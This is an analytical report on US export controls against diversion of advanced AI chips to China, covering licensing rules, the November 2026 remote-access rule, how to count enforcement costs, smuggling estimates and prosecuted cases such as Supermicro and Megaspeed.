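# What tighter enforcement against AI chip diversion costs legitimate trade and allied AI buildouts

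## How AI chips reach foreign buyers and how diversion is policed

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Companies install these chips by the thousand to train and run AI models, and two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, design many of them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the restrictions. Many other countries can buy the same chips with few or no formalities, so a Chinese buyer who cannot get them at home can try to get them elsewhere. This is usually called diversion, which means moving a controlled chip, after a sale that looked lawful, to a country, user or use for which BIS granted no licence. Measures against diversion also affect buyers who have not diverted any chips.

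Suppose a Malaysian company has ordered Nvidia servers from Dell for a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and plans to rent the computing power to local banks. On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, says Dell and Supermicro then told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. A BIS rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to all four countries had taken effect a week earlier. Nobody outside the companies knew whether the halt was temporary. As far as the reports show, it applied to whole countries, so a clean record would not have helped the Johor company.

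The suspicion concerned other firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner that had come under scrutiny for possible illegal diversion of chips to China. Washington put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on a trade blacklist, and the data-centre company DayOne then cut ties with the unit (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026). Malaysia's government was by then working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Because of how chips are sold, a seller in California or Texas cannot easily tell the Johor company apart from a front.

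### Who knows the end user

Nvidia and AMD design chips that other companies manufacture. Nvidia sells much of its output to server makers, so it often knows Dell or Supermicro better than the company that will use the machines. Even so, in November Nvidia could stop orders that buyers had placed with other companies.

The contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes the chip, and a packaging company encloses and tests it. Both know the designer but have little reason to know who will use the chip, so BIS asks them to check the designer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer has approved or authorised status or they can rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. The concern is that a designer could use a foreign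 factory to make chips that China could not otherwise obtain.

Server makers put the chips into complete machines. When they sell directly, they know the buyer, the delivery address and any plans the buyer shares. When they sell through a distributor, they may know only the distributor.

Distributors, resellers and freight forwarders deal with the smaller buyers, and several of the schemes that US prosecutors have described worked at this point. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's review of enforcement, summarises three:

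- In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Straw purchasers claimed that the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in US warehouses replaced the manufacturer's labels with an invented brand and declared the goods as "adapters".
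- Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no role in the chip industry, allegedly placed orders with fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand.
- ALX Solutions, a California company, allegedly shipped through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and listed them as the final recipients. Its founders had set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question.

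In each case the paperwork showed an acceptable customer in an acceptable country. An honest order from Johor has much the same paperwork, with a contract and a Malaysian address for a company the seller has never visited. Some warning signs separate diverted orders from honest ones. Morrison Foerster lists payments from a firm not named on the order, a buyer with no history in computing, and a site without the power and cooling to run the chips. A new company building its first data centre may still show one or two of these signs for innocent reasons.

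The data-centre operator has the machines on site and knows who pays to use them, but this knowledge can be split when one company owns the site and another runs the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian group. A landlord in YTL's position can see the racks and electricity bills but needs the operator's cooperation to learn whose work the machines are doing.

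The last link in the chain is the cloud customer, who rents computing power over a network. The customer knows what the computing is for, and may have a parent company abroad or pass the capacity on to customers of its own. Good information about the end user is therefore several contracts away from the American companies that answer most directly to BIS.

### Licences, and how far US law reaches

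An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Whether a sale needs one generally depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS sorts goods by classification number, and advanced chips and the computers that contain them have their own numbers. The main measure for chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

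An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. For some destinations and buyers, BIS starts from a presumption of denial that the applicant has to overcome. For others, it decides case by case. BIS can change how it reviews applications without changing who must apply. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement.

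US export controls still apply after goods leave the country. A re-export, from one foreign country to another, can need a licence, and so can a transfer within a single foreign country. In January 2026 a European company settled with BIS for $1.5 million over a transfer entirely within China, in which its subsidiary there had passed chipmaking items to a Chinese factory on a US blacklist.

The rules also cover many goods that were never in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can control a foreign-made item if the item, or the equipment that produced it, is the direct product of US technology or software. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how BIS has widened this rule with successive updates. A chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to an assembly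 plant elsewhere in Asia and on to Johor, and BIS can still require a licence for the shipment to Johor. The study also found that US allies mostly have no equivalent of this rule or of the American blacklist, and that where they can restrict named users, their powers are narrower. The decisive permission for a buyer abroad therefore often comes from BIS.

### Diversion and remote access

Smuggling cases involve physical chips that somebody relabels, ships through a third country or hands to a different owner. Remote access means using chips over a network, usually by renting them, without possessing them. An engineer in Shanghai can send data to a data centre in Johor and get the results back while the hardware stays where the seller delivered it.

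Before November 2026, US law generally allowed this. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains BIS's reasoning that the cloud provider was not the exporter when a customer created controlled technology on rented machines and downloaded it.

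Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for use in another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. Such a provider would need a licence to buy the chips for its own Malaysian data centre, but could generally rent the same chips from a Malaysian company that had bought them lawfully.

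There were exceptions. In May 2025 BIS set out restrictions on some AI training work for users in certain countries, and its January 2026 rule on sales to China attached conditions to remote use of the chips it covered. BIS now makes assertions about the legal status of older data-centre deployments, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those assertions contestable. Some rentals that operators thought were lawful may therefore end up in dispute.

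The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to give BIS express authority over remote access. BIS acted under its existing powers in November, saying it aimed to treat remote access more like physical shipments (BIS 2026). An operator that serves Chinese-headquartered companies on a large scale now needs a licence, and a change in how a chip is used after delivery can trigger the requirement. An operator can therefore break the rules without moving any chips, so proof that a chip is still in Johor is no longer enough to show that its use is lawful.

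### The enforcement tools

BIS and the Justice Department have several ways to prevent diversion or punish it:

- A destination licence requirement applies because of the country the chips are going to, whoever the buyer is.
- An end-use control applies because of what the chips will be used for, wherever they are.
- Due-diligence duties oblige sellers, foundries and data-centre operators to check a customer's identity, ownership and intended use.
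- The Entity List names organisations, Speedmatrix being a recent case, to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses.
- Prosecution by the Justice Department punishes knowing or wilful violations with fines and prison, while BIS pursues civil penalties alongside it.
- Inspections, which BIS calls end-use checks, test whether a buyer and its stated use are real, and ALX Solutions failed one in Singapore.
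- Location verification is a technical or physical check that a chip is where its seller said it would be.

BIS can also put pressure on governments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, warns that the agency will consider import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. BIS has more money for this work because Congress raised its budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent.

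### US controls since 2022

The rules have changed often, and not always in the direction of more restriction.

- **October 2022.** On 7 October BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Nvidia went on selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, which BIS later judged almost as useful for training AI models.
- **October 2023.** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to a much larger set of chips. The licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries dates from this rule, which took effect in November.
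- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, a worldwide, tiered licensing system for AI chips, along with the due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers.
- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. At the same time BIS published guidance on the warning signs of diversion.
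- **January 2026.** BIS opened the way to licensed sales of some older chips to China, and the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on those chips when they passed through the United States.
- **November 2026.** On 19 November the rule on remote access took effect, with licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule.

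The diffusion rule stayed on the books for eighteen months after BIS said it would not enforce it, and exporters had to work with it in that state. The rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement on Chinese-headquartered companies as it applied to the most powerful chips, so exporters asked whether that requirement had lapsed too. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance at the end of May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the 2023 requirement was still in force.

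## Which losses count as costs of enforcement

If the Johor company's servers never arrive, the company loses something, and Nvidia may too. That loss should count as a cost of tighter enforcement only if it would not have happened with the existing controls enforced as they were before. Comparing with free trade instead would attribute to every new measure the whole cost of keeping advanced chips from China, which American firms have borne in some form since 2022.

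### Compared with what

The choice of which losses to count can change the estimated cost of enforcement by billions of dollars, as Nvidia's H20 chip shows. Nvidia made the H20 to comply with the limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement began, and took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments. It reported that H20 sales fell by $4.0 billion the next quarter.

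These large losses came from the export control itself, not from a crackdown on diversion. The government had narrowed what Nvidia could lawfully sell to China, so the figures are no guide to what it costs to police sales elsewhere. They are also Nvidia's own figures. An estimate of enforcement costs would have to count only previously lawful sales that Nvidia lost because of extra checks, licences or caution, and Nvidia's accounts do not divide its revenue that way.

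The November 2026 rule is better measured against the licensing requirements applied in practice before it than against those on paper, because buyers and sellers had planned around the former. Most Malaysian buyers needed no licence on 18 November but did need one on the 19th. Compared with the diffusion rule, which was still on the books but unenforced, the November rule looks like a relaxation.

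Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025 and barred sales to it. Nvidia stopped these direct sales 17 months before the rule, so their loss counts as neither a cost nor a success of the rule.

The shipment halt is harder to attribute. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026), Nvidia and its partners were holding servers back while they worked out how the new rule applied to them. The rule did not order a halt, and it lets companies with a US headquarters receive chips in the five named countries without the new destination licence if the exporter files reports. Refusing or halting trade that the rules allow, to avoid legal risk, is called over-compliance. It counts as a cost of enforcement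 if it would not have happened without the tightening, although BIS could prevent some of it by issuing clearer guidance, without weakening enforcement. But the Megaspeed scandal was at its height in the same weeks, and Nvidia might have slowed some shipments anyway, so blaming the rule for the entire halt probably overstates its cost.

### Diverted sales, honest sales and rented computing

Some of the sales that tighter enforcement stops would have ended in diversion. Stopping them is the purpose of enforcement, so they don't count as a cost, even though the seller loses revenue. Rogelberg cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the report is right, an estimate of lost sales based on everything Nvidia used to sell in the region includes billions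 of dollars in sales that the controls were meant to prevent.

A legitimate sale that is lost or delayed is a cost of enforcement. Suppose tighter rules stop 100 orders, and investigators later establish that 10 came from front companies. Of the other 90, 70 ship three months late and 20 are abandoned by their buyers. The cost is then 20 lost orders and 70 delays. A trade association might overstate it by reporting all 100 stopped orders, while an official who counted only the 10 fronts would report almost none. In practice, nobody knows how many orders came from fronts when they are stopped, and much of the argument about enforcement is over that number.

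Computing power that data centres rented to Chinese companies while it was lawful to do so fits neither description. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each. An operator already above that threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

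BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and said in its announcement that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. By renting, Chinese-headquartered companies got much the same computing power as they would have from chips they could not buy without a licence. If one accepts BIS's reasoning, the rent that operators lose is like the revenue from a smuggled chip and should not count as a cost.

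Operators can answer that BIS's long-standing position generally allowed such rentals. A Malaysian operator that bought chips lawfully and signed long leases with a Chinese customer relied on that position. It smuggled nothing and loses its income because the law changed. BIS also does not treat all such computing as harmful. It will review licence applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

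The operators have the stronger argument about the accounting. Lost lawful rent is a real loss to an operator and its host country, but it comes from widening the control, so it should be counted separately from the cost of enforcing the old one. Someone who counts it that way may still think the loss is worth bearing. If an operator drops a recommender-system customer that the rule exempts, however, the lost rent is an ordinary honest sale lost to over-compliance.

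### Adding up the cost without counting twice

The cost of a tightening can be written as a sum:

Cost = C + D + R + I + S

- **C** is extra compliance spending, such as staff, lawyers, audits and software.
- **D** is the cost of delay on orders that go through in the end.
- **R** is the value lost when sellers refuse honest orders.
- **I** is the value of investment that companies would have made but now do not.
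- **S** is business that moves for good to rival suppliers, Chinese ones included.

Each term is a difference from the baseline, so a company's existing compliance department does not count, only what the company adds to it. Official burden figures help little even with C. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that the agency's standard application form takes 29.7 minutes. That may be a fair guess for filling in the form, but it leaves out the time to trace a customer's owners. It also leaves out the wait for an answer, which belongs under D.

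The terms overlap, and most inflated totals come from adding them without correcting for this. If the Johor company abandons its data centre because it cannot get servers, the value of the lost project already includes what those servers would have earned. Entering the project under I and the company's refused order under R therefore counts the same loss twice. If the company buys Chinese servers instead, Nvidia's lost sale can go under R or S but not both. The buyer loses only the difference between the servers it wanted and the ones it got. Later orders that Nvidia loses because the customer has changed systems should go under S. A delayed order that the buyer eventually cancels has to move from D to R, and compliance spending that a seller recovers through higher prices should not be counted again as a cost to the buyer.

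Measuring losses by revenue causes a different kind of error, because a seller that loses an order also avoids the expense of filling it. The seller loses only its margin, unless it has already paid for the goods. In the case of the H20, Nvidia had already bought or ordered the parts, so it lost nearly the whole price of the chips it could not sell, less whatever it could recover. The $4.5 billion charge is part of that loss, so adding it to the lost revenue from the same chips would count the parts twice.

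### Who loses when chips are scarce

A single total also doesn't show who bears the loss, which depends heavily on whether the seller has other customers waiting. Suppose the Johor order would bring Nvidia $100 million. About $75 million of that would be gross profit, at the 74.9 percent gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter to April 2026. The Johor company expects its project to earn $20 million more than it costs.

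Now Nvidia refuses the order. If chips are scarce, other buyers are waiting, and a company in Ohio takes the chips at the same price. Getting them early is worth $15 million to the Ohio company, and redirecting the order costs Nvidia $1 million. If chips are plentiful, everyone who wants them already has them, so Nvidia makes fewer.

| Gain or loss, $ million (invented figures) | Scarce market | Slack market |
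|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −1 | −75 |
| Johor company | −20 | −20 |
| Ohio company | +15 | 0 |
| Total | −6 | −95 |

The Johor company loses the same amount either way. Nvidia loses almost nothing in the scarce market, and an American official who counts only American companies would see the refusal as a $14 million gain. Chipmakers' accounts are therefore a poor measure of the cost to allies, especially when demand is strong. If the Johor company had been a front, its $20 million would not count as a cost, and stopping it in a scarce market would benefit the honest buyer next in line.

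The Ohio company could equally be an American cloud provider with a data centre in Johor, since the November 2026 rule exempts US-headquartered companies from the new destination licence. Malaysia would then still get the servers, but an American company would own them.

Late 2026 looks much more like the scarce market. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. On 17 November, after BIS released the rule, Nvidia forecast about $130 billion for the following quarter. Analysts had expected $125.25 billion on average, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The forecast excluded data-centre computing sales in China, and Nvidia also raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia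 Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

Nvidia evidently did not expect the rule to reduce its sales much. The forecast is weaker evidence about the shipment halt, which became public nine days later. Fast growth does not prove a shortage either, because sales could double while supply kept up with every order. The January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China is better evidence. In the text that the Federal Register released, a licence requires, among other conditions, that exports to China not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users, and that shipments of a product to China and Macau not exceed half of the volume shipped to users in the United States. Such conditions make sense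 mainly if selling chips to one buyer can leave fewer for another.

Redirecting chips still has limits. The next buyer needs a building with enough power, and Nvidia warned investors in its report for the April 2026 quarter that shortages of data centres, energy and capital could delay its customers' projects. Some products are also harder to redirect than others. After the licence requirement, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one unrestricted customer outside China, a fraction of what it had been selling in China each quarter. Servers for Johor should be easier to redirect, because the same models sell everywhere. Redirecting also depends on chips being scarce, so the same rule could cost Nvidia very little in 2026 but a great deal in a year when supply catches up with demand.

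### What Nvidia's Singapore revenue measures

Trade figures seem to offer a way to put numbers into this sum, and one has circulated since the halt. Nvidia recorded $104 billion in revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than in the previous twelve months. Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026) attributes the number to the Financial Times. Nvidia (2026) reported worldwide revenue of $215.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January, so almost half of the company's business appears to be at stake in Singapore.

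The $104 billion is Nvidia's sales by the legal entity that made them, not a count of chips in Singapore. Until mid-2025, Nvidia's filings grouped sales by the customer's billing location, which gave Singapore a much smaller total of $9.0 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $10.2 billion in the quarter to July, or about $38 billion a year at that pace. Those figures didn't count chips in Singapore either, because Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

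Nvidia added that US-based customers had placed over 99 percent of the orders for controlled data-centre computing products that it billed to Singapore, a figure that Fortune (2025) also reported. This figure describes who placed the orders, not where the machines went. Dell and Supermicro are US-based customers, so if one of them orders chips, builds them into servers and delivers the servers to Johor, the order still counts towards the 99 percent.

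Since its report for the quarter ending October 2025, Nvidia has broken down revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered, and it no longer lists Singapore separately. It later restated the April 2025 quarter the same way, so that quarter's sales can be compared under both methods.

| Quarter to April 2025, $ billion | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.7 | 25.7 |
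| Singapore | 9.0 | no separate line |
| Taiwan | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Other | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Total | 44.1 | 44.1 |

The change of method added $4.9 billion to the revenue attributed to the United States and $4.1 billion to that attributed to China. Chinese-headquartered customers were evidently paying for a good deal of hardware through addresses outside China. That alone is not evidence of diversion, since Nvidia could sell them the H20 without a licence until 9 April. The new method also lowered the share of revenue from customers outside the United States from 53 percent to 42 percent, with no change in where the chips went. EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026) reports that the share fell from 50 percent in the July 2025 filing to 31 percent in the October one, but part of that fall comes from the new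 method.

Nvidia's reasons for the change are in dispute. It came soon after Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, but Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that public information cannot show whether one led to the other. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the new presentation was meant to show investors where the chips ultimately went. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, objected that a customer's headquarters cannot show that. Nvidia supports his point in its own filings, where it warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters. The old method had the same weakness. It never reported by shipping destination, though it is easy to misread that way, as The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell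 Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) did.

Estimating what a tightening costs Malaysia requires knowing what sellers deliver there and to whom. Neither of Nvidia's methods provides this information. If Nvidia cancelled Dell's order for the Johor company, the lost sale would appear in Nvidia's accounts under the United States.

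## How much diversion there is, and the chipmakers' case that it is overstated

Tighter enforcement is easier to justify if smugglers divert one exported chip in ten than if they divert one in a thousand. Nobody has counted the diverted chips, because the people who know where they went have good reason to keep quiet. Researchers have estimated the number from news reports, court papers and trade records, but their ranges are wide. Nvidia maintained for years that no chips were being diverted, until its CEO, Jensen Huang, told Congress otherwise in December 2026.

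### The chipmakers' case

Nvidia said in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion," according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that Huang claimed for years to be certain of this, while he was trying to build Nvidia's business in China.

The chipmakers' position was partly reasonable. Nvidia's largest systems are racks that weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling and a heavy power supply. Nobody can carry one off unnoticed, and the buyer has to install it in a building that inspectors can find. Nvidia also supports only the systems it has authorised, so owners of smuggled machines get no replacement parts or help from its engineers. Companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a data centre would normally avoid that risk.

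The evidence against the chipmakers' case was weak in places. Much of it came from journalists' interviews with sellers in China, who often used false names. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed recent estimate, includes 2,400 chips from a broker who calls himself William and 4,800 from another known as Mike. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two of them may offer the same chips.

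Prosecuted cases are also small relative to Nvidia's sales. The largest involves $2.5 billion of servers over two years, little more than 1 percent of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026 alone. On this view, a government that slows shipments to several countries because of such cases mostly burdens legitimate trade.

### Early estimates

In 2023 the question was still mostly about the future. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thought that only hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year. They then asked how many could get there in 2025 if Chinese buyers made a determined effort and nobody took new measures to stop them. They worked through two scenarios:

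- Many shell companies place small orders with distributors, which yields about 1,500 chips.
- A few working cloud companies act as fronts and buy in bulk, which yields about 14,000.

Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips, with a 95 percent range from 150 to 200,000. They put the top of the range at about 4 percent of all controlled chips that would be made in 2025, which makes the central figure roughly 0.1 percent. They kept the estimate low partly because of a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. Nvidia's argument about heavy racks rests on the same intuition.

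Less than two years later, one of the same researchers published a much higher estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The core of its model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles in a year, with both inputs taken from press investigations. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

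The paper states its confidence inconsistently. One passage says the evidence strongly suggests that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but the published range starts at 10,000. At about $25,000 a chip, the price implied by two cases in Epoch AI's table, 140,000 chips would have cost $3.5 billion. That is about 3 percent of Nvidia's $115 billion in data-centre revenue for the fiscal year to January 2025.

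### The 2026 estimate and what drives it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its estimate for 2025 alone is about 280,000 chips, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips count for more than one H100.

Epoch AI combined two estimates, repeatedly drawing random values for each uncertain input to get a range. One estimate is based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and starts with alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that total because some reports are wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered schemes.

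A rough version of the calculation shows which step matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the hardware in the largest case went to China, and between none and all of the missing chips in the second largest. Taking the midpoint of each brings the list down to about 190,000. A further cut of 20 percent for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. Dividing by the share of diversion that has come to light gives the total:

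| Share of diversion that has come to light | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 190,000 |
| 25 percent | 600,000 |
| 10 percent | 1,500,000 |

These three totals nearly reproduce Epoch AI's own result for this half of the model, a median of 530,000 with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. So most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its median of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but if half of all diversion has surfaced, the total would be only about 300,000.

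Almost 90 percent of the list's total comes from two cases that no court has decided: the alleged scheme involving Supermicro servers and the chips missing at Megaspeed. Without them, the total is roughly 30,000.

The other half of the model starts in China, where selling controlled chips is legal and dealers advertise. Like the CNAS paper, it multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each sells. It uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, which gives a median of 700,000. The two halves roughly agree, but some of the same chips and cases appear in both. The published estimates also borrow from one another. Epoch AI took much of its seller model from Grunewald and Fist, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, based a 2025 figure on Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024. The three similar results are therefore weaker confirmation than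 they seem.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, if smugglers tried hard | 5,500 chips | 150 to 200,000 | 0.1 percent of controlled chips made, at most 4 percent |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year (1 to 40 percent) |
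| ChinaTalk, as cited by Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | about a sixth of China's computing power |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, a third of China's |

If the later estimates are right, the 2023 forecast was far too low. Epoch AI's central figure of 280,000 chips for 2025 exceeds the top of the earlier range.

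ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Using that total, Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 would be about a quarter of China's computing power instead of a third.

To judge the burden on foreign buyers, it is most useful to compare diverted chips with all AI chips outside the United States. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 28 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is outside the country. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 5.6 million would be abroad. The estimated 660,000 diverted would be 12 percent of those, with a range of 5 to 29 percent. The share of exports would be somewhat higher, because the 5.6 million includes chips that China made itself.

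None of these smuggling estimates covers remote access or measures how much computing power the data-centre part of the November 2026 rule will affect. They also end eleven months before the rule took effect.

### Customs and procurement records

Trade statistics provide newer evidence that does not depend on what sellers tell reporters. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Importers have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, because US law forbids the trade but Chinese law does not.

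Such gaps can have innocent causes. Two countries may value the same goods differently, or one may record where goods were made and the other where they were last loaded. Some servers may also contain no controlled chips. But the gap, like the court cases, suggests diversion, and the data come from officials with no commercial interest in the matter.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments in trade data for 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These amounts are tiny compared with the billions in the estimates. C4ADS counted only chips that documents explicitly named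 and considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, so they are evidence that diversion happens but a poor guide to its size.

### What prosecutors allege

US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, on 19 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors charged him and two other men tied to the company with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. The indictment describes $2.5 billion of server sales to a front company. Prosecutors specifically trace $510 million worth of those servers, about a fifth, to China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI quotes another passage of the indictment, which alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

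The other cases are much smaller:

| Case | Chips, by Epoch AI's count | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 | A plea deal indicates that the chips reached China |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | Allegation |
| Janford Realtor | 400, of an older model | Allegation |

Grunewald and Fist report that Singaporean authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

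Nvidia can fairly point out that these sums are small beside its revenue. But the number of prosecutions depends partly on how hard agencies look. When the CNAS paper appeared, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) counted only seven export enforcement actions across all goods in the year so far, six of them for Entity List violations, and BIS had almost stopped adding names to that list after October 2025. Cases also surface late. In the Supermicro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

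After the March arrests, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's denials of chip smuggling had misled officials into granting licences for sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case tests those denials more directly, because Nvidia knew the company and inspected its data centres. Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

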